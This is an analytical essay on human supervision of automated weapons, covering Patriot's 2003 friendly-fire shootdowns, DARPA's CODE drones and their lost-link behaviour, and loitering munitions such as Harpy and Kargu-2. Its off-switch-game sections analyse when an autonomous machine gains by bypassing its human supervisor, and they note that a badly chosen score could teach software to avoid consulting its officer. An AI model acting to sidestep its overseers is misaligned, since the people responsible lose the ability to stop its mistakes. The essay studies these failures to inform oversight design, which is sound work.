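US, British and NATO policies all rely to some extent on people being able to stop a weapon. Experience with Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, suggests how hard that can be even for a crew at the controls. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three aircrew.

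Patriot's task is tightly bounded. A battery defends the area around it, its interceptors fly for a short time, and the battery cannot go looking for targets. Both shootdowns began with a misidentification that people failed to catch, rather than with a machine pursuing an objective too widely.

### How Patriot classifies and fires

A battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and a computer classifies each track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. This signal is a radio challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The classes include ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars and so threaten the battery. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the interceptor flies to a calculated meeting point after launch, receives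 corrections by radio and tracks the target with its own radar as it closes in.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

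Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the Gulf War of 1991 because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to manage each step. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war trusting the system too much, and he warned about this in a 1992 paper.

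In the 2003 war, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board's review of its performance (2005).

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams (names from Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*, 2003).

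The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

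The battery was operating "autonomously", which here meant largely cut off from higher command. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft. It also noted that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

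US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, but that one contributory factor was that the rules of engagement did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The British explanation is more useful because some transponders will always fail, and a battery's crew cannot inspect them.

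### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready status. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier after a mission. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns. Near Karbala, Patriot equipment registered a false ballistic missile. Ding's study of software's role in military accidents, *Machine Failing* (2024), explains that when Patriot radars were close together and tracking the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles.

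Hawley writes that the tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order led the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed him.

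Central Command gave a different account, which The Washington Post reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. They also seem to conflict on punishment. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement, while Central Command said that no discipline was warranted. Both statements could be true if nobody acted on the recommendation.

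The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was nearly isolated, and its computer had misidentified a real aircraft. At Karbala, several crews were in contact with one another, and the missile on their screens was probably a false track created by their own equipment. The contact did not help because their reports were not independent. If the radars jointly created the false track, a second battery's report of it was almost no evidence that the missile was real.

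### Why the veto failed

In both cases, Patriot crews could hold fire or abort an interceptor after launch. But they had little time and poor information, and their training discouraged both options.

The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the war described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for hours. When something does happen, they are slow to work out what is going on, because the computer has been handling the situation for them. Hawley considers it in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise such a system reliably.

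A longer warning would have helped only if the crew could check the computer's label, because an operator with no other evidence is in a weak position to overrule it. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, that systems did not share their data as people assumed, and that a battery could be "very much alone".

The Army also trained crews to trust the system in conditions where false alarms were likely to make up a large share of all alarms. When real targets are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce many false alarms for each correct one. The Board counted 9 engagements of enemy missiles during about 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only one for every 20,500 sorties but 18% of its 11 engagements.

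These figures do not show how often supervision worked. The Board's public summary has no count of the false alarms that crews correctly ignored, and its full report is classified.

The US definition of an operator-supervised weapon dates from 2012, but it can be applied to the events of 2003. It requires that operators can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. Patriot met this requirement if a working veto and an abort command are enough, but the battery in Kuwait did not if operators must also be able to tell in time that a target is friendly. The same equipment might have met the stricter reading with full communications, criteria written for Iraq and a crew that had practised on false alarms.

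The second reading is better, because an operator who cannot recognize a mistake cannot stop it except by luck. It also means a weapon can be properly supervised in one deployment and not in another. The definition is about design, so a reviewer who looked only at the design could miss the difference. Senior officials might not examine the weapon at all, given the exemption for supervised local defence.

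Requiring a person to approve each shot would not necessarily have saved the Tornado. The British report describes the crew as deciding to engage and launching the missile. If the system was waiting for their approval, the engagement was semi-autonomous by the US definition, but the crew still saw the misleading symbol and had a minute to act. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Such systems had for years been required to have "positive human control", but Hawley says that in practice this could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the control station.

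Much of this went wrong during procurement. According to Scharre, whom Ding quotes, testers had found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training. Ding blames a development process that fixed the requirements early and did not test whether crews could work with the system until near the end, when major changes were too expensive. The contractors met their performance requirements and left operators to deal with the system's trouble telling friend from foe. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that, for newer weapons, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

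A key performance parameter could cover supervision directly, for example by requiring ordinary crews to reject a set share of false tracks within one minute, with degraded communications and many friendly aircraft nearby. A manufacturer could not meet that requirement just by adding an abort button.

### The case for automation

People without automated weapons also attack the wrong targets. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

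Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat but thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude. Patriot's record is a reason for caution even there, because the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft and the system twice wrongly classified what it detected as a missile.

The stronger argument for automation is speed. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who must approve each shot may be overwhelmed, and so may supervisors who intervene too often. Hawley, one of Patriot's sharpest critics, accepts this. Automation also protected troops in 2003. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

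This justifies automatic fire during a mass missile attack, but it is a poor reason to use it when missiles are rare and friendly aircraft are common. A commander can change modes as the threat changes, but Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. The Board expected future wars to involve missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, when a crew would need more control than switching modes provides.

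### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, reacted to White's death by forbidding them to fire without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in the campaign and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles to stop. Hawley says the decision took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

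The Army added oversight of engagement decisions, updated the software and displays, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considers the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong the most important change. But training did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. In later tests of software upgrades, crews made similar mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script.

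The British board recommended, among other things, more work on the reliability of the Tornado's IFF. The commander who reviewed the recommendations added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of failure.

### The 2026 counter-drone guidance

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for another kind of air defence, weapons that stop small drones. In the memorandum, which the Pentagon released on 2 October, he tells officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone requests as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

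Under the guidance, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a news item based on the department's announcement. Officials can grant interim approval if tests indicate low or manageable risk. Once a weapon has passed a safety review, the services will review it again only if its configuration or use differs, or if a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who denies a request must record the reason, and requests left unanswered for 30 days go to Hegseth's office.

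A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, changed who receives completed legal reviews and deleted a line saying that a deputy general counsel would help coordinate "a fielding review". It also directs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Deleting the line does not cancel the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons.

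Neither version is reported to change the directive or any requirement for human supervision, and the department says existing policies on operational use still apply. Safety and legal reviews are still required, but they now have to move faster. An official who wants more time has to justify the delay, but the guidance puts no similar pressure on one who approves a weapon too soon.

The rule against repeating safety reviews could matter most for supervision. It makes sense when a second base wants the same jammer for the same job, but Patriot became more dangerous in Iraq because of its surroundings, with thousands of friendly flights overhead and one battery's communications equipment still in transit. If reviewers treat crowded airspace or a missing data link as a new use or a material change, they will reassess whether a crew can still recognize a false alarm in time. But they could apply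 an approval from a quiet test range to a base beside a busy airport if they consider only the hardware and software.

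## DARPA's CODE programme and what a requirement to work without communications rewards

In 2014 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme for uncrewed aircraft whose supervisor might be unable to communicate with them. CODE produced software that lets a group of aircraft search for targets and attack them together under one person's supervision, with little or no communication.

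A requirement to work without communications rewards persistence. Whether it also rewards open-ended optimization depends on the rest of the requirement and how testers score performance.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's April 2014 solicitation covered four areas of research, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). DARPA wanted aircraft that could manage their own equipment and flight paths in abnormal conditions, and teams of aircraft that could build a shared picture of their surroundings and plan from it. The other two areas concerned the human supervisor. DARPA wanted an interface through which a commander could set objectives and step in when necessary, and an open software architecture to help commanders keep control through jamming and bad weather.

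DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), a notice inviting companies to two meetings, said that existing missiles could not adapt to a changing situation and that existing drones depended on large crews. The notice counted cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft, so the concept included aircraft that do not return. The aircraft would help one another. For example, one with a long-range sensor could guide a less capable one to a target, or several could look at the same object from different angles to identify it better.

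DARPA expected one human supervisor to command six or more aircraft. In *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), the programme manager, Jean-Charles Ledé, compared the aircraft to wolves that "hunt in coordinated packs with minimal communication". The aircraft would recommend actions, and the supervisor would approve them, reject them or tell the team to collect more data.

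By 2016, whether CODE's software needed approval for a new plan had come to depend on rules set before the mission. In an example from DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), a commander circles a few aircraft and part of the map on a screen, then tells those aircraft to search that area. The software divides the search among them and reassigns their old tasks to the rest of the team. Depending on the rules, it then either carries out the new plan or waits for approval. DARPA's public descriptions do not specify what happens if the rules require approval and the commander is out of contact. The programme's web page, *CODE*, adds only that the aircraft would engage targets "under established rules of engagement".

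### What the aircraft did when the link failed

In early flights at China Lake in California, CODE's software controlled the direction, altitude, speed and sensors of small drones called RQ-23 Tigersharks. The main aim was to get the test infrastructure working, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software.

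The more revealing tests took place later in 2018 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Over three weeks, up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones received objectives from a commander, who supervised them at first. Testers then degraded or cut communications and denied the aircraft satellite navigation for long periods. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and carried on without live human direction. They searched for and engaged both targets that planners had listed in advance and "pop-up" targets that appeared during the mission. Simulated air defences protected the targets.

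"Intent" means much less here than in the 2017 British doctrine, which required a machine to understand why its commander wanted something. The CODE aircraft kept to the purpose of a plan they already had. If the commander had changed the plan after the link failed, the change could not have reached them.

In February 2019, six Tigersharks and as many as 14 simulated aircraft flew four more runs while the test team activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA (2019) explained that before CODE, a drone that lost contact with its operators reverted to its last programmed mission. The CODE aircraft instead shared information and adapted to targets and threats as they appeared. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for, so the tests did not show how well the software would work at full speed.

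DARPA reported that the aircraft met their objectives even with communications and GPS unavailable. It did not say in its announcements how many targets the aircraft found or missed, how often they misidentified targets or broke off an attack, or whether they stayed inside their assigned areas without GPS.

The government owns the CODE software, and Naval Air Systems Command took it over in 2019. The next year the software flew on the Avenger, a much more capable, jet-powered drone (General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine*, 2020). A person ordered an air-to-air search, and the Avenger carried it out with five virtual wingmen, flying under the software's control for more than two hours (The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission*). On a later Avenger flight, according to General Atomics' *Live Fused Tracks for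 Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path*, engineers used the CODE software to connect an infrared sensor to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward.

Raytheon's version of CODE took part in a US Army exercise at Yuma in 2024. The drones received a general mission instead of a route. They detected radio emissions and sent the locations to a ground station, which dispatched other drones to confirm the targets and simulate a strike. Raytheon's parent company, RTX (2024), says people gave guidance only for critical decisions. But the simulated strike depended on a working link to the ground, so the exercise is weak evidence of how the drones would behave without one.

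### Four lost-link behaviours

Designers can vary how much discretion an uncrewed weapon has while it is out of contact. The table applies four options to the radar-hunting drone, starting with the one that gives it the least discretion.

| Behaviour | What the drone does | What it still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Return or ditch | Flies home, or comes down somewhere safe | Its route |
| Finish an authorised engagement | Attacks the one radar an officer has already selected, then leaves | Its approach and timing |
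| Search a set area for listed targets | Attacks any radar of a listed type inside the area until its time runs out | Which radars, and in what order |
| Replan towards the objective | Finds another way to open the valley to bombers, perhaps by attacking a command post | Targets and means |

Under current US policy, a drone is semi-autonomous if it only finishes an authorised engagement, and autonomous if it searches for listed targets or replans. The 2012 directive's condition on lost communications allowed drones to finish authorised engagements.

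CODE went at least as far as searching for listed targets, since its aircraft engaged targets that appeared during the mission. The aircraft also replanned, though DARPA did not publish how much a new plan could differ from the old one. The older practice of reverting to the last programmed mission has no fixed place in the table, because what the drone did depended on its program. It returned if the program contained a route home, but may have carried out a strike if one was programmed.

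A drone with less discretion can do more harm than one with more. A drone that attacks a selected truck two hours after losing contact may kill people who have since climbed aboard, while one that searches an empty desert for radars may endanger hardly anyone.

### The case against always aborting

If every drone goes home when it loses contact, an enemy with enough jammers can defeat them all without shooting at any. The enemy would put the jammers around its most valuable sites, so the drones would work only where they were least needed. People on the drones' own side could also be killed, because any bombers following a few minutes behind may fly into range of radars that the drones did not attack.

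This is a convincing argument against always aborting, but it does not justify replanning. A drone that finishes an attack on a radar chosen by an officer is just as hard to stop by jamming as one that makes a new plan. The best argument for giving the drone this extra discretion is that targets move. DARPA meant CODE for "highly mobile ground and maritime targets". If a truck-mounted radar drives off before the drone arrives, permission to attack it at its old position is useless and the drone has to search.

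Drones that continue without a link also have a new weakness. An enemy who can't stop them with jamming may try to mislead them with decoys, and no supervisor will be in contact to notice.

### How a completion score chooses between designs

Suppose the government tests two designs for the radar-hunting drone in 100 trials each, with communications cut. The numbers are invented, and DARPA has not published CODE's pass marks.

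| | Correct hits | Wrong hits | Aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A aborts when unsure | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Design B continues when unsure | 92 | 8 | 0 |

If the requirement is to hit the correct target in 85% of trials, B passes and A fails. An abort counts as the same kind of failure as a wrong hit, so the company that builds A loses the contract because its drone is cautious, even though nobody asked for a reckless one.

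Now let each wrong hit cancel out *c* correct ones. A scores 80 and B scores 92 − 8*c*, which makes A better when

80 > 92 − 8*c*, or *c* > 1.5

Whether 1.5 is a demanding figure depends on what the drone hits by mistake. If the drone hits an inflatable decoy, the main loss is the drone itself, and *c* could be close to zero. If it hits a civilian airport's radar, few officers would accept a value as low as 1.5.

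Another option is to give credit for correct aborts. Assume that both designs faced the same trials and both hit the correct target in the 80 clear cases. In the 20 doubtful ones, B was right 12 times and wrong 8 times, so 8 of A's aborts were correct and 12 were needless. If a correct abort counts as a success, A scores 88 and passes the 85% threshold along with B. It would still lose a contest decided on the highest score, 88 to 92, unless wrong hits also carried a penalty. With a credit of *v* for each correct abort, A is better when

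80 + 8*v* > 92 − 8*c*, or *v* + *c* > 1.5

With full credit (*v* = 1), A scores higher if the penalty for a wrong hit is at least a little more than half the value of a correct one.

Testers must credit only correct aborts. If they credited every abort, a drone that always aborted would score 100 instead of 8. To tell which aborts are correct, they have to know what each target really was, which is easy on a test range and much harder in a war.

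The penalty also determines how sure the drone should be before it attacks. If aborts earn no credit, an attack has a positive expected score when the probability of having the right target is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 60% at *c* = 1.5, equal to B's success rate in the doubtful trials, and 90% at *c* = 9.

If the requirement were 85 correct hits and no more than two wrong ones, neither design would pass, and the companies would have to improve the drone's ability to recognize radars. One way to do that is to look from several angles, as DARPA's notice proposed. Testing for that limit on wrong hits would take far more than 100 trials, because even a drone with no wrong hits in 100 trials could have a true error rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence.

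### When a machine gains by deferring

The score also affects whether a machine has any reason to consult a person while it still can. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this using a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximize value for the human but is uncertain what the human values. The action's value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth zero.

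A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so waiting preserves the good outcomes and prevents the bad ones. Compared with the best alternative, the robot gains

the smaller of E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0)

where P means probability and E means the average value. These are the expected benefit of the actions that the human would allow and the expected harm of those that the human would stop. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

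Suppose one of the doubtful radars has a 60% chance of being a correct target, and a wrong hit cancels out one correct hit. Attacking is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and aborting is worth 0. Asking an officer who can tell whether the target is correct is worth 0.6, so the drone gains 0.4 by deferring instead of attacking on its own.

The result weakens if people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. A simpler assumption is that the officer is wrong at the same rate about every target. Asking about the doubtful radar is then better than attacking as long as that rate is below 40%. If the drone is 95% sure of its target, the rate must be below 5%. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide and a misleading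 symbol on the screen might not have met that standard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the same danger, that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

Making the machine uncertain about everything is a poor remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A drone that can pick its own targets, routes and timing has many possible actions, so the loss could be large.

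A score that counts only correct hits, with no penalty for wrong ones, removes the incentive to ask. Attacking the doubtful radar has an expected score of 0.6, while asking first has an expected score of at most 0.6, and less if the officer sometimes refuses a good target. Software trained on such a score could learn to avoid contact with the officer. DARPA did not describe CODE as learning in this way. Its contractors worked from about 20 selected behaviours, and Ledé, by then an Air Force adviser, described the concept as "play-based tactics", which people could write for each mission.

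The game is less useful once the link is lost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a human deliberately switching the robot off from a random event, such as a lightning strike, shutting it down. Only the human's decision carries information about what the human wants. Jamming is the enemy's decision, so it is no evidence that the commander wants the attack to stop. It also prevents the drone from asking, so the drone must attack or abort on its own estimate. If a wrong hit is as bad as a correct hit is good, attacking the doubtful radar is worth 0.2 and the drone attacks. If a wrong hit is three times as bad, attacking is worth −0.6 and the drone aborts. A machine that defers perfectly while in contact may therefore attack as soon as contact is lost.

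The drone could also try to restore the link, for example by climbing. If one wrong hit cancels out one correct hit, this is worth doing as long as the lost time and added danger are no worse than losing 0.4 of a correct hit. The original game has no such trade-off because it assumes that waiting has no downside.

### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. But a drone near its target often has information its commander lacks, such as the exact signal it is receiving. The commander, in turn, may know that friendly troops have just captured the site.

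Garber, Subramani and colleagues analysed this situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their main example, an assistant program has code that will delete some files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth zero, and running it has the following values.

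| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the average value of running it is −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so the user agrees. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy sometimes bypasses the user, even though the user is perfectly rational and both sides want the same result. Part of the reason is that a user who knows the policy can infer that any request concerns the newer code.

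A drone could work similarly, attacking when a mistake would do little harm and asking the officer when one could be disastrous. The officer would learn something from being asked.

A machine can always defer to a human without loss if the human has all of its information, and it never needs to defer if it has all of the human's. Garber and colleagues found that when each has information the other lacks, giving the human more can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the whole number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

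Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which giving the machine one more possible message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. This bears on CODE, which was supposed to work over low-bandwidth links as well as with none. A slightly better radio should help the team achieve more if both sides use it well, but it will not necessarily make the aircraft consult their commander more often.

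These are existence proofs, and Garber and colleagues ask how often such cases arise in practice. Their model assumes a single round, a rational human, a payoff shared by human and machine, and no penalty for consulting the human. It also has no enemy who can jam the link or send a false order to stop. The policy is optimal only under the stated payoff. If that payoff leaves out the harm of hitting the wrong target, a drone that bypasses its commander can be optimal and still do what the commander would have forbidden.

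### Persistence and freedom of choice

A requirement to work without communications does not always reward open-ended optimization. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates using its own gyroscopes needs no communications link and does not choose its target. If the targets are known and stay still, a company can meet the requirement with a bounded machine like this, which would probably be cheaper.

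CODE is better evidence for the claim because it combined the loss of communications with conditions that a fixed script could not handle. The targets moved, so the aircraft had to be able to choose new ones. DARPA planned to test them against "an active, unpredictable adversary", so they also needed to find other ways to reach their goal when a plan failed. According to DARPA, they could recruit other CODE aircraft from nearby friendly forces. This loosens an often overlooked limit on effort, the number of aircraft a commander commits at the start.

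The commander, not the aircraft, set the objectives, and engineers selected the behaviours. How close the system came to open-ended optimization therefore depended on how broad those objectives were and what limits came with them.

A requirement that a drone keep working under jamming can also include firm limits, such as a set time to stop, because a timer works without a communications link.

A limit that depends on fresh information is a harder problem. A drone out of contact cannot be told that the commander has cancelled the raid or that friendly troops have arrived, and the longer it continues, the more likely such a change becomes. In another invented example, there is a 5% chance each hour that the commander will call off the attack. After two hours without contact, the chance that the commander still wants it is about 90%. If hitting one unwanted target is bad enough to cancel out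 nine correct hits, the earlier rule requires at least 90% confidence, so the drone's permission to attack should expire after about two hours even if it recognizes every radar perfectly. If it might also misidentify the radar, it should stop sooner.

Procurement officials can test for this difference by cutting the link and placing two radars that the drone would normally attack, one just outside its area and the other within reach only after its time has expired. If an attack on either counted as a failure, a company would gain nothing from a drone that worked around its limits.

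## Drones and loitering munitions that attack without a data link

CODE's aircraft engaged virtual targets on a test range, but weapons that can attack without a link to an operator have also been used in war. Most of them are much simpler than CODE's aircraft, and many are single-use loitering munitions.

Nobody can call back a drone or loitering munition once it is out of contact, but its task may still be bounded. Whether it is depends on what counts as a target, how far and how long the weapon can search, and whether a person had chosen the target before contact ended.

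### Harpy and its successors

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy drone in the 1980s to attack air defences. A crew launches it from the ground or a ship, and it dives on radars it recognizes. IAI advertises Harpy as "fully autonomous" and says the crew needs no prior intelligence on the target's location.

Harpy finds a radar by its transmissions, so it doesn't have to interpret images. Zachary Kallenborn makes this point in a Verge article that Rešlová reprinted in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study on a Red Cross website. He says a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. But the signal identifies only the type of radar, not who is standing beside it. If both armies had bought the same model, the signal alone might not show which army the radar belonged to.

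Evidence on how Harpy's nine-hour search begins and ends is weak. According to Weapons Parade, a hobbyist website, planners set the search area before launch, Harpy returns to circling if the radar it is attacking stops transmitting, and it destroys itself if it runs out of fuel without finding a target.

Harpy's most goal-directed behavior is to go back to circling when it loses a radar's signal. Crews often switch off their radars because weapons can home in on the signals, and Harpy can wait for them to switch on again. It has no other way to respond, such as looking for the vehicle that carries the radar or working out where the crew might move next.

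A crew that keeps its radar off for nine hours survives, but bombers can fly past it in that time, which is much of what the attacker wanted. IAI describes Harpy's purpose as creating a safe corridor through enemy airspace. The commander's objective is therefore wider than the weapon's, and Harpy can help achieve it without representing it.

IAI's later Harop has a camera and a satellite link, so an operator can select targets throughout a flight of up to six hours, FlightGlobal reported. Another later design, the Mini Harpy, combines a camera with a radar seeker, and IAI's sales brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types".

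A buyer could still require an operator to approve each target. But if the Mini Harpy is used as the brochure describes, it can attack a much broader class of targets than its predecessor, because it can also strike objects that aren't transmitting. A radar crew could no longer protect itself by switching off its radar, and the driver of a lorry that resembled the radar vehicle would also be in danger.

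### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, that dives on its target and explodes. It became famous because of two sentences in a report of more than 500 pages, published in March 2021 by the Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors an arms embargo (United Nations, 2021). The report described an offensive that began in March 2020, in which forces of the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, fought troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

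According to the panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" (it gave the Kargu-2 as an example) and other loitering munitions "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

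The passage establishes that the panel believed Kargu-2s were in use in Libya and could attack without a link. The panel's list of embargo violations gives 27 May 2020 as the date it identified the Kargu-2 and names Turkey as responsible. (The same list includes a Harpy.)

The passage does not describe any particular attack that a Kargu-2 carried out by itself. The word "or" allows the reading that the armed drones did the hunting, and "remotely engaged" could describe a pilot watching a screen. "Without requiring" a link describes what the weapons could do, so the link may have been working throughout. Only the word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 searched for targets instead of finishing an attack on something an operator had picked.

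The panel's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", which The Verge took to mean casualties among Haftar's forces, but in context the phrase seems to refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems in the previous sentence. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

Experts read the passage differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the attack used machine learning. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but thought people did not necessarily know whether it had been. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Even someone who watched an attack might not be able to tell whether the drone was acting autonomously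 because, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is flying it.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously. According to The EurAsian Times, he told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any time before the strike. He said the company used autonomy only for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the panel's account and said that Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order.

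These denials could be true even if the drone can attack without an operator. Its software already handles much of target selection by distinguishing people from vehicles, and pressing a button may be the only step left to the operator. If so, the panel and the company could both be right about what the drone can do, and their disagreement would be about how crews used it in Libya. Neither has published evidence that settles this.

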